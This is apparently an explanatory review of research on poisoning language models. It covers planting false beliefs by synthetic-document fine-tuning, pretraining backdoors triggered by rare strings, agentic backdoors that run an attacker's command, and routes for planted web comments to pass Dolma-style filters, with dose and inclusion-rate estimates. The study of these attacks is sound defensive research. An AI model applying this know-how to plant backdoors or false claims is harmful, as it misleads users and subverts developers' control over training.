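Despite this evidence, credibility may still matter on the open web. In each run, the researchers changed the apparent credibility of every synthetic document at once, so the model never saw a reputable source and a dubious one disagree during fine-tuning. The runs therefore didn't test what would happen if a false blog post about Hallowby contradicted the history society's page. The researchers cite earlier work in which models did learn to favour sources that had proved reliable.

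The researchers also varied how many different writing prompts had produced the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, models trained only on paraphrases of the narrative answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at using it in estimates and related problems. Paraphrases alone can teach a model what happened at the foundry, but it seems to need texts that approach the story in many different ways to work out what else must be true.

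### A model that believes its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the effect of synthetic document fine-tuning without training a new model for each claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in a tag before its document. They then put a new false claim in the tag and tested whether the model would treat the claim as its own knowledge.

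An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. It did so 65% of the time after training on documents about 100 other claims, and 86% of the time after training on documents about 10,000.

In a separate test, the original model went along with the claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without saying that the claim came from the prompt. This suggests that, unless developers train it otherwise, a model may repeat a claim from a page it finds through search and still tell the user where the claim came from. But the claim in this test was a tagged statement in a developer's instructions, and chatbots may treat web pages differently.

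Even after this training, claims in the prompt held up less well when challenged than claims a model had learned from its own set of documents. The researchers raised the scores by adding training that rewarded the model for not naming its source, but they warn that this partly optimises the measurement itself. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, up to about 90% of answers followed the claim, but never more than 20% did so without naming the prompt.

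The example answers show that a model can build a coherent account from very little source material. One prompt contained a single sentence about the "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem", an invented rule that central banks must raise interest rates during deflation. When asked for talking points, a Llama model with the same kind of training produced an eight-point history of the theorem. It included a 1931 handbook of monetary policy, a rise in US interest rates that supposedly confirmed the theory, and a reaffirmation at the Bretton Woods conference. The sentence supplied the theorem's name, date and content, and the model made up the rest. An account of the Hallowby closure could likewise combine a few true details from one page with a lot of plausible invention.

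### How many restatements it took

A single narrative was enough source material for each false claim that Slocum and colleagues planted, but they trained the models on many restatements of it. Their main runs used 40,000 documents per claim, and they also tested 500, 2,000 and 10,000. The false claim typically began to show in answers somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, the models reliably gave the false answer to direct questions about claims that were subtle or concerned events before the cutoff. For egregious claims, adding more documents continued to strengthen the effect.

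Many of the restatements can be repeats of the same documents. When the researchers kept the length of training fixed but used only 2,000 different documents, the model processed each one about 20 times, for the same total of 40,000 exposures. It learned the more plausible claims as well as before, but for one egregious claim, the share of open-ended answers that supported it fell from 80% to 50%.

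A model needs far fewer documents to recall a simple fact than the thousands it needs to hold on to a claim through an argument. Berglund and colleagues had good results with 30 wordings of each fact, as long as the question followed the same order as the text. These experiments give little idea of how many documents a model would need between those two extremes to give a merely coherent answer.

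Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on 40 false claims, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each, then tested it on 80 other claims placed in the prompt. The model believed the new claims without naming the prompt 21% of the time after training on one document per claim, and 32% of the time after 500. Because the test claims were not in the training documents, these figures measure how well the habit of trusting the tag carried over to new claims, not whether a model can learn a claim from one document. For their comparison models, which did learn individual claims through training, the researchers used 10,000 documents each.

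A false claim about Hallowby might need fewer than 2,000 documents, because most of the planted claims had to displace something the model had already learned, and hardly any model has learned why the foundry closed. Pretraining would raise the number, because the documents would be a much smaller share of the text. Synthetic documents made up half of the fine-tuning text in these experiments, whereas 2,000 documents of 500 tokens would be one part in 3 million of a collection of 3 trillion tokens. The three real pages amount to three restatements, or a few more if other sites have copied them. That is enough when the pages are in the model's prompt, but far below any number that produced a robust account through training in these experiments.

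## Training experiments that plant a triggered behaviour

Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to plant a false claim, even in fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, even in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. The same number worked in smaller models trained on far less data. Whether a false answer about the Hallowby foundry would be as easy to plant depends on why the same number was enough across model sizes.

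### From shares to counts

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Under the fixed-share assumption, the attack seemed to become less practical as models and their training sets grew.

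Some attacks on later stages of training had used far fewer poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 in instruction tuning to make T5, an older Google model, treat chosen phrases as negative. They didn't vary the amount of clean data, so they couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning, so this susceptibility might offset the dilution of poisoned examples in larger training sets.

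### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, making 72 models.

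Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish when the trigger is in the prompt and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

The researchers measured the trigger's effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50 on that text. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

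With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it never worked. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

which is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22, and the attack still succeeded. The table combines these shares with the training curves that Anthropic describes in its summary of the study.

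| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Point in training when perplexity began to rise | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 75% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |

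The smallest model learned the backdoor last and least strongly, although its training data had the highest share of poisoned text. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes largely overlapped.

250 is an approximate threshold, because the researchers tried only three poisoned-document counts. In the two largest models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so 150 might have been enough for them. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250.

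### The same model with more data

In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more data, which diluted the poisoned documents. Their ability to learn from fewer exposures could have cancelled out this dilution, roughly as the formula from Gu and colleagues predicts.

The extra runs with the two smaller models provide a better test, because the data grew fourfold while the model stayed the same size. Even in the smallest dataset 100 poisoned documents failed, and even in the largest 250 succeeded, so the number needed rose by a factor of less than 2.5. It would have risen fourfold if the attack needed a fixed share of the data. The curves suggest that the actual increase was much smaller than 2.5-fold, since each model's perplexity began to climb after a similar number of poisoned documents whatever the amount of data.

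This is strong evidence that this backdoor does not require a fixed share of the training data, but weaker evidence that it requires an exactly fixed number of documents. The experiments compared only three counts, so the number needed could grow with roughly the two-thirds power of the amount of data and still fit the observed successes and failures. The range of data is also narrow by current standards. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 94 times the amount suggested by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Souly and colleagues used at most twice the suggested amount.

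### A change of language

Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. To use less compute, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They trained for 300 steps and varied the share of poisoned samples between runs, from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different shares reached similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples.

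The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the triggered behaviour when the researchers packed many of them into each batch. They suspect that its weights must be updated on poisoned text a certain number of times, and a packed batch uses many samples in a single update. This probably matters little in practice, because an attacker on the open web would rarely have several documents in the same batch.

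They also started from three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000 steps. Each model learned to switch languages after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. Models that had already trained on more clean text were no more resistant. But four batches contain about 4,000 samples, so this test doesn't show whether 250 would have been enough.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

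Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones, and the amount of harmless data had little effect on the success rate. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the language switch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

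In the formulas the researchers fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth. They caution that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

The number depended much more on the training settings. A 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. The number may also depend on model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion. So the number is "near-constant" when the amount of clean data changes, but it can differ between models and methods.

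The number of documents is also an inconsistent measure, because one document can contain more poisoned content than another. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned fine-tuning examples. The attack succeeded 57.7% of the time when each example mentioned the target five times and 26.0% when each mentioned it once. Ten long pages may therefore have quite different effects from ten short ones.

### Why the Hubble models showed dilution

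Wei and colleagues measured dilution in their Hubble models, which seems to conflict with a near-constant count. They also kept model size fixed as the data grew, so growth in model size can't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different numbers of copies. In Hubble, dilution affected texts with a few copies or a few dozen, but recognition of biographies with 256 copies was near-perfect even in the larger corpus. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 and 500 documents. At such counts, an effect may be so close to its maximum that moderate dilution doesn't noticeably reduce it.

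Another difference is that no honest document contains the trigger, so no other text competes with the planted behaviour. Provided the model learns the association at all, the simple formula for conflicting documents gives that behaviour a share of 100%, however much clean text there is. But this can't be the full explanation, because no honest documents contradicted Hubble's invented biographies either.

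The biographies may still have faced a weaker kind of competition from ordinary web text, which contains many sentences that say where someone studied. Each of these pushes the model towards some other university, whereas hardly any ordinary text affects what the model predicts after a nonsense trigger.

A fine-tuning study supports this explanation. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a preference that appeared in answers to ordinary questions without any trigger. Its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. When no trigger separates the two kinds of example, clean ones can counteract poisoned ones directly. However, 40% of the examples in both mixes were poisoned, far more than is likely in pretraining.

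Clean data can help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on poisoned number sequences kept answering in English. With clean sequences for other users added to the same poisoned ones, it answered in German when the prompt contained the name "Michael". The clean examples may have helped the model learn that the name distinguished the two cases. So the effect of clean data can depend on how it relates to the poisoned data, as well as on how much of it there is.

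The simplicity of the backdoor probably matters too. All 250 documents teach the model one behaviour, which is to stop predicting sensible text after the trigger. The random tokens differ from document to document, so the model doesn't have to memorise them. To recall a biography, by contrast, it has to store a particular person's university, birth date and email address.

In the knapsack theory of Gu and colleagues, an ideal learner stores whatever reduces prediction error most per bit. A gibberish backdoor takes very little storage, yet it can reduce the error on hundreds of tokens in every poisoned document. It therefore saves far more error per bit than a fact that appears equally often, which suggests that the backdoor could be worth learning even if it appears much less often.

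The German backdoor and the one that removed refusals are more complicated, but they also use abilities the models already had. Pythia could write some German before the poisoning, and Llama could have answered harmful requests if its training hadn't taught it to refuse. The poisoned examples taught the models when to use these abilities. To plant a false claim about Edith Marl, an attacker also has to teach the model new content.

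The two studies also used different measures. A model passes the perplexity test if its output becomes sufficiently disordered, whatever words it produces, while many of Hubble's tests require it to supply a specific missing detail.

With yet another measure, the poisoning rate clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law,

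Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and the values of *C* and *a* change with model size and training time. They used larger poisoned shares than most backdoor studies because they were studying general damage. Poisoning can therefore damage a model's overall quality according to its share of the data while a backdoor depends mainly on the number of documents.

Dilution affected Hubble's biographies more than the backdoor, and the most plausible reason seems to be that the backdoor faced weak competition and involved a simple behaviour. None of these studies separates the effects of these two factors. A direct test would insert a trigger and invented facts into the same training data, at the same counts, then increase only the amount of clean text.

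### How the backdoor fades

After Pythia had learned the language-switch backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. In one run, the rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the forgetting of invented facts that Chang and colleagues measured.

The arrangement of the poisoned samples in training also affected how fast the backdoor faded. After poisoning, the attack worked almost every time on three models, but its success rate then fell at different speeds. The researchers drew no general rule from three cases. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

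The researchers also ran a small simulation of safety training, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full set reduced it to close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the training countered the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to match it.

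Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and the earlier evidence they cite is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors persisted through two common kinds of post-training, while backdoors that bypassed safety refusals mostly didn't. Other researchers found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

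### A harder behaviour after post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, took poisoned models through a full training process. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then trained them on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

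With 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 0.0% in finished agents of every size tested. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%, and with 50,000, it ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. The attack became reliable only with far more poison. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string.

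This is consistent with the earlier study, because the agent had to produce a specific working command, which is harder than producing random text. Where the backdoor failed, it isn't clear that post-training removed it. Pretraining on 250 documents may never have planted it, since the base models rarely produced the command either, though partly because they hadn't yet learned the format of the test prompts.

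The low-dose results are also too noisy to settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter agent, trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap is weak evidence that the extra clean data outweighed the advantage of a larger model. At the 0.1% rate, success rates in three runs of the larger model with the same kind of trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

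### What this means for a false answer

Souly and colleagues tested whether a special string made a model output gibberish, so their experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can change the answer to an ordinary question. Someone who asks why the Hallowby foundry closed doesn't type a special string, and the attacker needs a fluent answer that contains a chosen false claim. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as planting flaws in code or bypassing safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

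The number also refers to documents already in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only 0.13% of planted web comments would end up there, so an attacker might have to target between 100,000 and a million pages.

Still, a niche question is more like a backdoor than a popular question is. "Hallowby" is a rare name, so almost no other text affects what a model predicts after it. If an attacker added 250 false documents to the training data alongside the three honest pages, the simple competition formula would give the false account 250/253, or about 99%. The honest pages would hardly matter if the model learned from every document.

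It is less certain that the model would learn the claim at all. The Hubble biographies with 256 copies suggest that 250 documents about an insurance fire might well have an effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens. In a set of 3 trillion, they would appear about once every 12 billion tokens. Poisoned documents were nearly 12 times as frequent in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

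## Training experiments that plant false claims

For the poisoning to succeed, a model would have to repeat the claim that Edith Marl burned down the Hallowby foundry without a trigger phrase in the prompt. Researchers could test whether such a claim is easier to plant when there are few honest documents about the subject by pretraining a set of models, including 5, 50 or 500 false documents and 3, 300 or 30,000 honest ones in the training data. None of the studies described here does this in pretraining. The closest studies vary the mix of true and false text while further training a finished model, or compare popular subjects with obscure ones.

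Most early pretraining attacks used triggers. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues also included an attack without one, which planted texts that favoured one well-known company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the study showed false documents can shift a model's preferences during pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) compared poisoned models with unpoisoned ones. Clinical reviewers judged whether passages were harmful without knowing which model had produced them. Harm is a broader outcome than control over a model's answer, since a poisoned model could give dangerous advice without repeating any planted claim.

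### Popular and obscure subjects

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared ten pairs of subjects. Each pair had one popular and one obscure subject from the same field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. For each subject, they took accurate texts and changed the same detail in the same way in all of them. In the Nvidia texts, for example, they changed the company's founding year from 1993 to 1990. They then reworded, shortened and expanded the altered texts, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

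After the model was trained on 200 altered samples, the share of wrong answers about the changed detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for popular subjects and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The researchers estimate that it takes about 40% fewer samples to do the same damage when the subject is obscure.

This is the most direct evidence that obscure subjects are easier to attack, but it doesn't quite show that an attacker can more easily get a model to give a chosen answer about them. The measure counts every wrong answer, so a model that dated Nvidia to 1987 would score the same as one that gave the planted year. Page views are also only a rough measure of how many documents cover a subject. Lattice has its own Wikipedia page and is much better covered than the Hallowby foundry.

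Peng and colleagues repeated the test with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text mixed in. The attack did less damage, but obscure subjects remained more vulnerable. Because the added text wasn't about the subjects under attack, the test measures the effect of dilution by unrelated text, not of competition with accurate documents. Even when the planted text made up only 1% of the fine-tuning data, that was a far higher share than a few web pages could reach in pretraining.

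The researchers suspect that a model stores facts about popular subjects in several places and links them to related facts, so some of the knowledge survives an attack. As this explanation predicts, smaller models and models compressed by removing some of their weights were more vulnerable. A simpler possibility is that the model assigned lower probability to the obscure facts to begin with, so a weaker attack was enough to change its answer.

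False details about Nvidia also caused errors about its competitor AMD, but false details about an obscure subject hardly affected related subjects. The altered models' scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points. A successful attack on Hallowby would therefore probably have little visible effect on the model's other answers.

### Changing the mix of true and false texts

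Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the ratio of false to true texts. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only short texts about 52 facts. Each text stated either the fact or a fixed false version of it, for example that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. The training settings imply that each model processed roughly 900 texts per fact.

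When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the results at 50% don't support this. At most ratios, about 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version.

The simple competition formula says that a false claim's share of the probability equals its share of the relevant documents. It predicts that the planted answers' share would be 10% at the lowest ratio, 50% at the middle one, and 90% to 100% at the two highest. If 30% of answers in these experiments matched neither version, the planted answers made up about 10%, 43%, and 79% to 91% of the rest. Shares lower than predicted are what one would expect if the models retained some of what they had learned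 in pretraining. The match is only suggestive, because the formula describes the probability of one answer and these figures count answers across 52 facts.

When every text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or around 77 texts per fact by the same arithmetic. The models tended to hold the correct preference through many checkpoints and then switch within a few.

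Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, the opposite of what the Nvidia and Lattice comparison suggests about obscurity. However, they didn't match the wrong answers for plausibility. The hockey question was among those that shifted most, and "ball" is a much more common word than "puck". All 52 facts are also well known by Hallowby's standards, since even the specialised ones include the atomic numbers of familiar elements. The ten matched pairs are the better test of obscurity, although neither study counted the honest documents.

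The narrow training damaged the models in other ways. They became much worse at a test of everyday reasoning, while control models trained without false texts declined far less. When asked to justify a planted answer, models from early checkpoints gave fluent false explanations, but later ones repeated themselves. Planted answers were also less stable in Russian than in English. Real training collections cover far more than 52 facts, so the numbers of texts in this experiment are a poor guide to how many would be needed in pretraining.

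### False capitals against true ones

Tian and Rizoiu further trained models on sentences about national capitals, with 465 true statements for each country. For 11 of the countries, they added 500 or 1,000 statements naming a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The statements followed five sentence patterns, and the model processed the whole set three times. Control models received extra true statements in the same positions.

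To test the direct answer, the researchers checked which of the two capitals the model considered more probable. With 500 false statements against 465 true ones, the competition formula gives the false capital a share of

500 / (500 + 465) ≈ 52%

which is almost a tie. The two smallest models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases, or 55%. With 1,000 false statements, the predicted share rises to 68%. Because the test records only which capital is more probable, the false one should then win every time, and in both models it did.

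In the main comparison of eight models, which had between 0.5 and 48 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements made the models prefer the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. In separate runs, three larger models preferred the false capital on at least 98% of probes after only 128 false statements. The models had seen the true capitals many times in pretraining, yet the recent statements determined which capital they preferred. A good fit at two doses doesn't confirm the formula.

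The effect on decisions was much smaller. The researchers tested this with a game called Guess the Capital, in which a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. Four of the seven questions put the true and false capitals in different groups. The false capital beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or two if it wins a tie-break.

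The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital on 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than the truthful controls' answers did. The rule's tolerance for mistakes explains part of the gap between direct answers and decisions, but the gap already appears in answers to single questions. The smallest model preferred the false capital on every direct probe, yet on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models with truthful training.

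Repeating five kinds of sentence seems to have taught the models to complete those sentences more than to use the claim. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar weakness in models trained only on paraphrases.

Poisoning also caused wrong answers other than the one being planted. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may select a third city.

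A model that answers the direct question correctly may still have been affected by the attack. With 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick switched from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards.

### The bushfire story

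Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation in a second experiment. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained small Qwen models on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions of those passages, or on neutral text. They trained three models in each condition and gave each one 12 prompts about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. Of the 36 answers from the models trained on the posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected passages and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three models trained on the posts gave two, five and eight such answers.

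Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others reported 13 or 133 arrests. Tracing a claim by a marker can therefore be unreliable. If a false page claimed that Marl collected £4,000 from the insurers, a model trained on it might repeat the fraud story with a different sum. A search for "£4,000" would then miss the page's influence.

To find out whether the number or the legal wording in the posts taught the models the arrest story, the researchers trained them on new passages that combined each number with each wording. After training on passages with the arrest wording, the claim of arson arrests appeared in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. The claim never appeared after training on passages about charges, even when they gave the wrong number. Each figure comes from only 12 answers, but the wording had the same effect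 in all three pairs of training runs. Checking the figures in a document wouldn't catch a false claim of this kind.

Although there were only a hundred passages, they made up 1.76% of the training text, which would be about 53 billion tokens in a collection of 3 trillion. The experiment shows how a small model picks up a false account, but because the bushfires were a major news story, it doesn't test whether this happens more easily when honest coverage is scarce.

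### Getting false text into a training collection

The researchers in these experiments put the false text straight into the training data, but an attacker on the open web has to find a way to get it there. Carlini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated two possible routes in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*: buying expired web domains that published datasets still listed as sources, and editing Wikipedia. Both require the attacker to know which sources developers use. Wikipedia also supplies a small part of modern training collections, for example 0.067% of the documents in the open collection Dolma 3.

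In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Victoria Graf and colleagues studied a broader route, comments on other people's web pages. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, so they posted nothing on real sites. They then applied the text extraction and filters that produced Dolma 3.

About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and about 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. The filters worked in three stages. Rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, language checks passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality score passed 47.1% of what was left. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends with the comment in the training data is therefore

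0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the collection would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Counting only pages with comments raises the chance to about 4% and lowers the number of attempts to around 6,300. But Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. The estimate is also based on one open set of filters, and leading companies may use others.

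Using the same method, the researchers ruled out automated advertising as a route into training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code.

The filters also remove honest text. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. If the three Hallowby pages passed at the same rate, the chance that at least one reached the training data would be only about 20%. A local history page may pass more often than an average page with comments. But if none of the three got through and a false page did, the training data would contain none of those honest pages to compete with it.

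### Preferences planted in pretraining

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models from scratch to see whether planted comments would affect them. They reused three pairs of rivals from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short texts that praised one company over the other, repeating the texts until they made up a chosen share of the training tokens. They then gave the model 20 new texts and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's company than to the same text with the names swapped.

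The researchers set the dose as a share of tokens, so larger models received more planted text. The table gives a rough count of the planted texts at the lowest dose, assuming about 50 tokens per text. The other columns give the increase in preference, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted texts at 0.001% (estimate) | Increase at 0.001% | Increase at 0.1% | Increase at 0.1% after fine-tuning |
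|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 500 | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 1,200 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 2,100 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 5,700 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 10,400 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the effect grew with model size even though the share of planted text stayed the same. The larger models may have learned more from each planted text, or they may have seen more planted texts. The design can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether false-claim poisoning depends on the number of planted texts or their share of the training data. At the highest dose, the effect was about the same at every model size, perhaps because it had reached its maximum.

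The lowest dose for the largest model contains slightly more tokens than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but spreads them over about 40 times as many texts. An attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to place that many comments at an inclusion rate of 0.13%. The dose raised the model's preference for the attacker's company only modestly, from 52.5% to 63.7%.

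The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety data that contained no planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted texts had no labels marking question and answer, no measurable effect remained in the two largest models.

This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model tested was very small by current standards. The researchers also tested the models with chat formatting after fine-tuning but not before, which could explain part of the apparent fading, particularly for planted texts that looked least like a chat.

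The companies in the experiment are all famous, and the training data contains a great deal about them, so the experiment doesn't test a niche subject. Graf and colleagues suggest that poisoning may be easier in languages with little text online, because planted text could more easily make up a large share of the total. They didn't test this suggestion, which follows the same reasoning as the worry about Hallowby.

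### How well the defences work

Filtering removes most planted comments, but the filters assess the page without checking whether its claims are true. For example, they passed a page with a comment asserting that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The researchers had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise comments to get them past the filters, but the revised comments didn't survive significantly more often. One likely reason is that a comment is a small part of a page. De-duplication made no difference either, probably because each planted comment was on a different page.

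People may not be much better at catching subtle changes. Peng and colleagues asked 200 people to tell altered facts from real ones. The participants were right only 44% of the time, and they did worse on obscure subjects. A reviewer who knows nothing about Hallowby has no reason to reject 1909 as the year the foundry closed.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This defends well against some backdoors but poorly against false claims. When Graf and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a nonsense trigger for unsafe answers survived in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

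Further training doesn't reliably remove a false claim unless the new training data addresses that claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on geography statements that left out the affected countries. After this training, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Chang and colleagues saw invented facts fade during ordinary training, but their models had processed each fact at most ten times, compared with about 3,000 times for each false capital in Tian and Rizoiu's models.

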